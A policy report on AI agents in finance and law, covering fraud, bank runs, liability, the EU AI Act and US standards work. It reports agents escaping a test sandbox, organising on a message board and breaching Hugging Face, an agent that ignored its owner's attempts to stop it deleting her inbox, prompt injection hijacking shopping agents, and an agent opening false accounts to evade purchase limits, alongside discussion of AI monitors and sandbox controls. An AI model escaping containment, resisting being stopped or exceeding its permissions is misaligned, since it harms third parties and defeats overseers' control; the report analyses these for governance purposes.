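There is little public evidence of losses. In October 2026 Axios reported that large US banks had detected agents in customers' accounts attempting actions that seemed to go beyond the customers' instructions. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) summarises the report but gives no figure for stolen or misdirected money. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Axios named, denied having seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

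One reason may be that agents had made few payments until recently. An American Express executive told Fortune (2026) in April that there had probably been as many press releases about agent shopping as purchases. Muse and dots have launched since then, and some merchants now receive agent orders regularly. Retail Gazette quotes the head of Britain's Payments Association as saying that merchants' fraud filters, which look for human patterns of behaviour, sometimes block legitimate agents. So far the documented problems are mostly unwanted access and false alarms, and the larger dangers described below are projections.

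### Fraud, money laundering and sanctions

Fraudsters usually have to persuade victims one at a time, but a single hostile page can work on every agent that reads it, and agents that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses. Suppose that 10,000 agents read the page, 2% of them follow its instructions, and each sends $290. The criminal collects $58,000, even though every user had a $300 cap. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cap that protects each customer well may still leave the fraud profitable.

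Money launderers hide where money came from by moving it through many accounts. Ordinary software can already split a sum and forward the pieces. An agent could also open new accounts, answer an exchange's questions and choose another route when a company freezes a payment.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, wants crypto companies to pass on the names of the payer and payee. Countries may allow lighter checks below $1,000, so ten transfers of $950 could move $9,500 with less scrutiny. Companies should still watch for linked payments. The requirement doesn't apply when money moves directly between two private wallets, because no company is involved.

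States have an interest in this too. In a June 2025 update, FATF described North Korea's theft of $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The thieves did not need AI agents to launder the money, though agents might let them do it faster and with fewer people. But most crypto transfers leave a permanent public record, which investigators can use agents to follow.

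Sanctions evasion works in a similar way. Banks check the names of customers and payees against lists of people and companies they may not deal with, but a private wallet has no name to check. A company can also break sanctions by accident. Gamma Law gives the example of an agent that is told to cut transaction costs and routes a payment through an intermediary that creates legal trouble. US sanctions law can penalise the company even if nobody there knew who the intermediary was.

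### Many agents selling or withdrawing at once

Banks lend out most of their deposits and rely on customers not all withdrawing their money at once. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and can raise $1.5 billion in cash within a day. If agents manage a fifth of the deposits and all try to withdraw them that day in response to the same news, the bank will be $500 million short. Fast runs can also happen without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day using phones and ordinary online banking.

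Agents could make bank runs more common, because they can watch every bank at once and never put off moving the money. They could also drain deposits gradually, without any panic, by moving money to accounts with better interest rates. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood already let agents manage customers' money, and quotes an industry expert who sees this as a risk to banks' deposits.

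Financial markets face a similar danger. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that investors using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the speed of agents and the way they interact magnify risks to financial stability.

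Experiments so far are less alarming. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a trading task that economists had used to study herd behaviour in people. The models herded less than people did and relied more on their own information, although they could be induced to herd when it was profitable. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, had a ChatGPT model manage a bank's cash in a simulated payment system, and it sensibly kept some in reserve. But if many banks' agents held back cash at once, payments between the banks could slow.

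Neither experiment tested thousands of agents with real money, so the results don't rule out a bank run. Regulators also have little data. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. No agent-driven bank run or market crash is publicly known.

### How banks and payment companies have responded

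In September 2026 six large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for purchases by agents. They want every transaction to include a record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In the camera example, such a record would have shown a request for $300 next to a payment of $2,900. It would help settle who pays, and a bank that checked it before transferring the money could have refused the transfer. But the principles are not binding, and Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already going ahead.

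One of them is Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore. In the same month it introduced a business account that an agent can hold. Ant verifies the agent, tracks its actions in real time and lets the business intervene, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant also promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. If the camera buyer were a business with this account, Ant would cover the $2,900. This promise gives Ant a strong reason to prevent such losses, a reason the user's bank in the example may not have.

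Ant says no other payments company offers such a guarantee, although American Express made its narrower promise five months earlier. Ant's system also lets agents pay one another as little as $0.000001. Payments that small could be useful for buying data one item at a time, but nobody could review them individually. Visa and Mastercard have released their own tools for managing agent risk and are working with Ant on a shared way to identify agents, as Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

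Within one week in October, the large US banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Morgan Stanley then began blocking outside agents too. Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in, but customers can still let approved companies read their account information. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, and the bank is working with agent developers on rules for who is liable.

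The strongest reason for this caution is that nobody has settled who is liable. A bank that lets an agent use an account may have to refund an agent's payment that it could not distinguish from the customer's own. Read-only access avoids this risk and still lets an agent find a forgotten subscription or prepare a budget, but it can expose private information.

### The case against the refusals

Critics say banks also have a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. Sunil, citing the Financial Times, reports that banks worry about agents moving customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more. If an agent moved $10,000 from an account that pays nothing to one that pays 3%, the customer would earn $300 a year and her bank would lose a cheap source of funds. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare money, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley.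 A bank can monitor its own tool more closely than an outside agent, but if it blocks all outside agents, even safe ones, customers cannot choose a better one.

Britain already requires its largest banks to allow some of these transfers. Under a competition order, they must let customers use outside software to move spare cash automatically between their own accounts, free of charge, and in July the UK government proposed keeping this duty. Such transfers are less risky than shopping, because a hijacker gains nothing by moving money between the victim's own accounts. The US banks could therefore allow them without opening accounts to every kind of payment.

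The refusals may also increase password sharing. A customer who can't give an agent limited permission to pay her bills may give it her login instead. The bank then can't set a separate cap for the agent and may not know that an agent is using the account. Chase advises customers not to share their passwords, but Schwab's repeated blocks suggest that many try anyway. Nobody has published figures showing whether password sharing rose after October, so this part of the criticism is plausible but unproven. The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade group, backs a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would set federal rules for agents.

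For small payments, letting an agent pay only approved payees, up to a low cap, seems safer than either full access or a ban that customers get around. Moynihan's demand for human approval is easier to defend for large or unusual transfers, since a few seconds' delay matters little compared with losing $2,900. Requiring approval for every payment would defeat the purpose of many agents. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a speaker who called it unrealistic to rely on a human for all of an agent's actions.

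### Plans of the UK regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is trying to set conditions for agents instead of banning them. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it set out expectations for banks, technology companies and social media platforms.

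*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes what the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects of firms that use or deal with AI agents. A bank remains responsible for any agent it uses, even one from another company. When a customer's agent contacts it, the bank should work out how to recognise the agent and check what the customer has allowed. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from an agent or its wallet, and what they might owe if they do. A technology company may need FCA authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges loans or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the regulator added examples of good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits.

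A blanket refusal like the US banks' might be harder to sustain in Britain. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to try to get good results for ordinary customers, and Freshfields asks whether this might effectively oblige them to accommodate agents when customers want to pay that way. The duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, so a bank could cite it as a reason to refuse. The FCA plans to work through such questions with companies and policymakers in an "Agentic Policy Sprint". It has not yet decided who would pay for the camera buyer's $2,900. Parliament, not the FCA, decides which activities need authorisation.

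## The case for applying existing law to agents

The FCA's plans for agents start from duties that financial firms already have, such as a bank's responsibility for the software it uses. Many lawyers would take the same approach outside finance. The law can hold the people, companies and states behind an agent responsible, though not the agent itself, and most of the rules that bind them existed before agents did. Supporters of this approach want to apply those rules first, but they disagree on whether new ones should follow.

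### What states already owe one another

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and advocacy groups, has made the case for applying existing law at the international level. Talita Dias wrote its brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, in September 2025, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is a shorter version of the same case. The Just Security article argues that governments should not overlook the law they already have. Neither text opposes new agreements, and the article mentions, without disputing it, a call by more than 300 experts for a treaty on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would forbid.

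The principles of sovereignty and non-intervention already bar a state from using agents to cause physical harm in another country or to interfere coercively in its affairs, for example in an election. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state organ's actions count as the state's own. If a military cyber command launches an agent, the state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent chose the target, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) both conclude.

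The international rules on intervention and sovereignty cover only some of what agents do. Intervention requires coercion, and copying data is rarely coercive. Britain, among others, denies that sovereignty by itself is a binding rule in cyberspace. Most agents also belong to private parties, and a state is legally responsible for a private group's actions only if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Anthropic linked the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 to the Chinese state, but that link alone does not show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them.

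Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory. It could fill part of the gap, because it concerns what a state failed to prevent. The Partnership on AI would apply it to malfunctions as well as misuse, and to private as well as public agents. The best-known precedent dates from 1949, when the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

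A government seldom knows what an agent is about to do. The Partnership on AI accepts that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and says only that the duty "arguably" exists. But the summer of 2026 made some harms much easier to foresee. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that OpenAI agents breached an Australian government health website around September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Australia could argue that the United States knew of the danger by then and had done too little about it. The US government could answer that it knew of no particular test, and that states have never agreed on what reasonable steps would be. No international court has applied the duty to an AI agent, so the question remains open, but the argument for state responsibility is stronger than it was when the Partnership's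 brief appeared.

The UN's eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2015, are more specific. Under these norms, states should protect critical infrastructure, help another state when its critical infrastructure is under attack, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools. This gives a government an agreed basis for asking another to switch something off, though ignoring a voluntary norm is not in itself illegal. States should also not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" in cyberspace. In law only states and international organisations commit such acts, so a company's accident does not clearly fall under this norm.

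Human rights treaties legally require states to respect people's rights and to protect them from violations by others. A government that did nothing while agents leaked its citizens' emails might breach their right to privacy. But the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights, and most leading AI developers are in one of these two countries. Companies are covered only by the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask them to look for and reduce harm to people's rights but can't be enforced.

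Finally, international law provides remedies. A state that breaks it must stop and repair the damage. If it refuses, the injured state can go to an international court, respond with countermeasures such as sanctions, or turn to the Security Council. The Partnership on AI concedes that enforcement is weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and rivalry between the great powers often keeps the Security Council from acting.

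In the case of the pump seals, these rules give the Japanese company almost nothing. No state ran or directed the agent, so Japan would have to rely on the duty of due diligence. Brazil, Ireland and the United States knew nothing of the run, and a parts seller's six-hour failure is probably too small a harm to trigger that duty. Japan could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without US consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Ireland and Japan have both accepted it, so Ireland would be the easiest state to sue, even though its only link to the case is a rented machine.

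The result might be different if the agent had been flooding a hospital network and Japan had alerted the US government while the agent was still running. That government would then know what was happening, and a developer on its territory could stop the agent. Doing nothing would look much more like a breach. Due diligence may therefore be more useful for getting governments to answer urgent requests than for winning compensation afterwards.

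### Hacking law and intent

Within a country, the state can prosecute people and companies directly, but it usually has to prove what they intended. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. He thinks agents are testing this assumption and that Congress may need to act.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, centres on offences in which a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. No one at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the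 statute as it stands.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That is true, but the replacement changes the legal result. A company can be guilty of an employee's crime because the employee had a guilty intent, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that corporate guilt depends on the intent of specific employees. If an agent does the same thing, there may be no one whose intent can be attributed to the company.

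One clause of the Act covers damage caused recklessly. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests how a prosecutor might use it against a developer that tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. But the clause still requires the access to be intentional.

Two precedents show that existing law can cover accidental damage, but both involved someone who intended to access the computers. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, even though he had not meant to harm them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let car owners pursue a claim over the unintended effects of a remote software update that the company had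 deliberately sent to their cars. At Hugging Face, as far as is known, no person intended the agents to get in.

Prosecutors might instead argue wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding a fact that one strongly suspects. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that this can satisfy a requirement of knowledge. Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI let the test continue despite warning signs in May and June. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues similarly of the whole industry that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know. This is a good argument for carelessness but a weaker one for intent, because a company can know that its agents might break out and still not want them to.

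In August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled on a different part of the statute in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an agent that shops for its users. The court held that the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer, although Perplexity's servers direct its navigation. The court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity but left the main case undecided. It also said that a developer with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing a site.

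That reservation matters for both the real and the invented case. OpenAI's test had no outside user, so if anyone intentionally accessed Hugging Face, the company is the obvious candidate. The agent that ordered the pump seals ran on a machine the developer had rented in Ireland, so the ruling does not settle whether the owner or the developer accessed the Japanese shop.

It is also uncertain whether anyone hacked the shop. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not by itself a crime under the Act, as Lawfare, a legal publication, explains. Anyone could open an account at the shop, so opening dozens to get around a purchase limit may break only the shop's terms. The thousands of page requests better fit another offence, sending information or commands to a computer with intent to damage it. An owner who only wanted forty seals would lack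 that intent, unlike one who told the agent to knock the site offline. Japanese law has a similar offence of obstructing a business by interfering with its computers, which also requires intent.

A stranger who hijacks an agent may have guilty intent, but he never enters anyone's computer. He only publishes a sentence that the agent happens to read. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that gaps in cybercrime law leave this kind of prompt injection uncovered. The law seems more likely to apply if the stranger wanted to crash a site, since he used a command to cause damage. It is less likely to apply if he only wanted the agent to send him someone's invoices, because the agent already had permission to read them.

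### What Congress might change

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the Act to "AI agent operators", Mills reports. How well the bill worked would depend on the state of mind it required. If operators were guilty of everything their agents did, the shop owner would be guilty of a break-in carried out by a stranger who had hijacked her agent. If prosecutors still had to prove that the operator wanted the break-in, the bill would change little.

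Congress could choose a middle option, such as making it an offence to recklessly run an agent that breaks into a computer. Prosecutors could then use the warnings OpenAI received in May and June as evidence, without having to show that anyone intended the attack. A consumer who had no reason to expect a break-in would not be guilty. Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, partly because lawmakers are supposed to keep such statutes neutral between technologies. This offence could be neutral, since the same wording could cover a person who recklessly releases a self-spreading program.

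The government has shown little interest in charging developers. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who build models in order to commit crimes (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). A presidential order also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. Neither is aimed at a developer whose test went wrong. By mid-October, California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, but no one had filed criminal charges.

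### Suing a developer

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Civil claims are easier than prosecutions in one respect, because a victim of negligence does not have to show that anyone intended the harm, only that someone breached a duty of care and so caused a foreseeable loss.

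The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of senior lawyers, has published the most detailed account of how existing law might apply. Its opinions carry weight but do not bind judges. *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales* (July 2026) covers unintentional harm and concludes that English law can generally deal with it without a special regime for AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

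After 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a hacking agent leaving its test. Hugging Face would therefore have a reasonable negligence claim under these principles if English law applied. The taskforce is more lenient towards developers when a criminal misuses a system. It compares the developer to a knife maker, who is not normally liable for a stabbing. The developer could still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and had no suitable safeguards, or if the developer should have prevented the misuse and did not.

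Developers of general-purpose models get more protection from liability than those who build a tool for one task. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the developer is less likely to be liable if a business adapts such a model for a purpose the developer could not foresee, or fails to test it properly. This makes sense where the developer had no part in the later product. But almost every agent runs on a general-purpose model, so the companies that train these models may often be the hardest to sue. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) likewise concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

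Liability is hard to assign partly because several parties may have contributed to one harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task, and adds that open-weight models make liability even harder to divide. Each party can say that another should have prevented the loss. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, changed or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Srinivasan (2026). The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including which party was careless.

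A rule of strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, would avoid much of this. Lawfare has published the economic argument for putting the burden on developers, who choose the training data, design and safeguards and so are best able to prevent harm. They can also spread the cost over all their customers through the price. In Britain, however, strict product liability is mostly limited to physical goods and leaves out pure software. A revised EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, includes software, but it compensates individuals for injuries and damage to private property or data, not companies for lost business.

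Regulators could act in cases where victims can't. Several US state attorneys general are looking at their consumer protection laws, and some experts think the Federal Trade Commission could treat hacking by agents as an unfair practice. But these laws deal with how businesses treat consumers, and MLex (2026) reports doubts that they apply to an internal test of a product that nobody has bought.

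For the Japanese company, the possible claims look like this:

| Possible defendant | Claim | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in Brazil | Breach of the shop's limit of two per customer, which the agent accepted on her behalf; carelessness, if she ignored signs of trouble | She may not have known about the accounts, and a Brazilian court would have to recognise a Japanese judgment |
| Developer in the United States | Negligence, for offering an agent that opens false accounts to get around a limit | The company has no contract with the developer and needs its records; American and English courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
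| Data-centre company in Ireland | Probably none, unless it ignored a complaint | It could not see what the agent was doing |
| Stranger who hijacked the agent, if there was one | Deliberate harm | The company has to find him |

The owner is the easiest party to hold liable, though she may have done least wrong and may be unable to pay. The developer can pay but has better defences. Its terms of service may also pass the cost to the owner, since the taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between businesses in the same supply chain. Pursuing a case across three or four legal systems would probably cost more than a day's sales of pump seals. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the patchwork of national frameworks can itself make cross-border harm worse.

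### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive law written specifically for AI, but legislators drafted it before agents were in wide use, and it does not define "agent." *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Act still covers agents in two ways. The developer of the underlying model has one set of duties, and the agent built on that model is an "AI system" with separate duties that depend on what people use it for.

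Most of the heavy duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Agents that rank job applicants or judge whether a person should get a loan are high-risk, and their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An agent that answers customers' questions or writes code is usually not high-risk, even if it can delete a database. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026).

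| Duty | Agents it reaches | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | Any agent that someone uses in a banned way | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models; for the most powerful, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | Agents that run on these models, through the model's developer | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
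| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Agents that communicate with people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Agents in areas such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Agents built into machinery, medical devices and the like | 2 August 2028 |

Almost none of this would apply to the agent in the pump seals case. Ordering spare parts is not a high-risk use, and the agent would not have to disclose that it is an AI, because it deals with a web form rather than a person. A server in Ireland does not by itself bring the agent under the Act when its user is in Brazil and the shop is in Japan. If the developer also sells in Europe, it would have to assess the risks of its most powerful models, including the risk of cyberattacks. This is the Act's most relevant duty, but it applies to the model in general and would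 not limit this particular agent.

The Act also exempts research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether an agent that escapes from a sandbox by accident is being tested in such conditions. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face might therefore have been exempt even if OpenAI had run the test in the EU.

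Classifying agents by their use creates another problem, because the same assistant can order parts and sort job applications. A business that uses a general assistant for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties without realising it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act faces significant obstacles in governing agents. Nannini and colleagues go further on one point, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so in practice it could not lawfully go on sale once the duties apply. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

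The Act also does not compensate anyone, because fines go to public budgets. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their cases, but later withdrew it. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The summer's incidents have strengthened his argument, since they raised the question of who pays when a system does harm before its release.

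### Old law and new machines

Defenders of existing law can reply that judges have usually closed the gaps that new machines seemed to leave. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional principles of liability. *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes the legal scholar Greg Dickinson's warning that laws written in alarm at a new technology protect established companies and soon become brittle. General rules on property, contract and care have lasted because they do not mention any particular machine. The Perplexity case supports this point. Amazon's claim under a 1986 statute has failed, at least for now, but the company can still rely on its terms of service.

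The best example may be *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about two programs that traded with each other. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. A program cannot know that the other side has made a mistake, so the judges asked what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote it. He had set a very high price as a precaution in case market data ran out, not to exploit an error. B2C2 won, and the judges needed no new law to reach that decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the case a leading authority on responsibility for an algorithm's conduct.

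But the Singapore judges stressed that the program was deterministic, so it always did the same thing with the same input. The programmer had chosen the price himself. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and a judge would learn little about why an agent did so by asking what the model's makers had in mind when they trained it. Even the UK taskforce, which is confident about the common law, left open how liability works when agents act autonomously across many steps or when several AI systems contribute to a harm.

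The reply is convincing for ordinary civil disputes in which the victim knows whom to sue. It does not help with criminal law, where judges are rightly reluctant to stretch an offence to cover people Congress did not mention. It also offers little to a victim who cannot obtain the agent's records. Legislators have sometimes done better than judges. Britain legislated for self-driving cars before a series of crashes had reached the courts. The think tank interface points to the country's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough.

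Courts are also slow. More than two years passed between the release of Morris's program and the appeal ruling, and almost three between the cryptocurrency trades and the final judgment in Singapore. A court that ruled on the Hugging Face incident in 2029 would be judging precautions for models that developers had long since replaced.

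## The case for voluntary standards and stronger cyber defence

Courts may take years to rule on an AI agent, but a standards body can revise its guidance within months, and companies can follow it without waiting for a legislature. This is one reason many people in US policy prefer voluntary standards to new statutes. They expect security to come from good standards, wide adoption and better cyber defence, and they fear binding limits would mainly slow the countries that comply with them.

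### Security as a route to adoption

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, wants better security so that Americans will use agents more. In the institute's May 2026 paper, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that security worries keep companies and government agencies from using agents that would save them time. One of their examples is an agent that began deleting the entire inbox of its owner, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. It ignored her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

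Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, make a similar case in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They expect that without mature security practices, adoption will either stall or run ahead until a serious breach forces an abrupt correction.

Both papers recommend external controls that don't depend on the model being trustworthy, because developers can't easily confirm that retraining has removed a weakness. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, whereas in ordinary software, as Hayum and colleagues explain, a programmer can find the faulty line, change it and test the result. An organisation can give the agent only the data it needs, run it on an isolated machine and keep a record of its actions. A smaller, trusted model can also watch the agent and pass suspicious actions to a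 person.

The precautions an agent needs depend on its job. A coding assistant that reads only its own company's files is much harder to hijack than a customer service agent that reads email from strangers, even if both run on the same model. Crovitz and colleagues want guidance that organisations can adapt, because a commercial user may not need the precautions of an intelligence agency. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, though a statute could set a general duty and leave the details to standards.

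### The argument from competition

Supporters also argue that a country would harm itself by restricting its own agents while its rivals keep developing theirs. Suppose the United States made developers wait six months for permission to release each new model, and China did not. Since open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American ones, criminals could download a model of similar ability before American hospitals could legally use the new one to defend themselves. American companies would also lose customers abroad, and with them some influence over international technical standards.

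This argument is a strong objection to rules that cause long delays, but a weak one to lighter requirements such as reporting a break-in, which would hardly affect who builds the best model. It also assumes that rival countries don't regulate their own companies, but China already requires companies to file their public generative AI services with its internet regulator.

Competition between companies can be a reason for binding rules. Crovitz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that pays for strong controls on its internal agents may have less to spend on improving its models than a competitor that doesn't. A national rule would impose the cost on both, while a voluntary standard leaves the careful company at a disadvantage unless its customers reward the extra care.

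### What the US standards agency has asked for and produced

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate AI companies, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes support for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with one another's systems, and research on agent security and identity. The agency hopes to build public trust and avoid a patchwork of incompatible products, while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

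NIST began the initiative by asking companies and researchers to describe security threats and ways to counter them by 9 March, and to comment on a paper about agent identity by 2 April. It planned to hold sessions from April on what was holding back adoption in particular sectors. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back their use. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Their answers support the case for the initiative, but the respondents were not a random sample. For example, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers.

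NIST published its most concrete guidance on agents in October 2026, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. Several correspond to failures in OpenAI's test before and after the break-in at Hugging Face.

| What happened in OpenAI's test | What the agencies recommend |
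|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet from an isolated environment | Allow only listed connections, through a monitored gateway |
| Agents organised on an improvised message board | Use each machine once and restrict agents to intended channels |
| Staff let the test continue after an alert in June | Decide in advance how to respond to defined events, and automate the response |
| OpenAI traced the intrusion to itself four days after Hugging Face announced it | Give outside victims a way to report incidents |

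These measures might well have prevented or shortened the incident, but OpenAI could have taken most of them without any guidance. The agencies' main definition also excludes hijacking, because they count an action that results from prompt injection as an instructed one. The practices therefore deal mainly with harm from uninstructed actions.

The agencies advise developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers now rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because people can't read so much data. The recommendation will test whether companies voluntarily give up a practice that is expensive to replace.

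Later in October NIST staff published design principles for agent identity systems, and on 9 November the agency released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. It also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). None of these publications is yet a standard that products can be tested against. Nine months is not long for standards work, but OpenAI alone released several new models in that time.

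### Defensive agents and the US cyber strategy

In its seven-page cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt attackers, Cyber Daily reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), the administration also wants to streamline cybersecurity regulation, and it did not publish an action plan with the strategy.

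Security teams already use agents to sort alerts and look for weaknesses. The R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* describes systems that can also isolate a machine as soon as they detect an intruder. At a hospital, an agent might notice at night that a nurse's account is copying thousands of patient records. It could cancel the login and disconnect the computer within seconds, then leave the case for a person to review. But if the nurse was running an approved backup, the agent would have locked staff out of records they may need.

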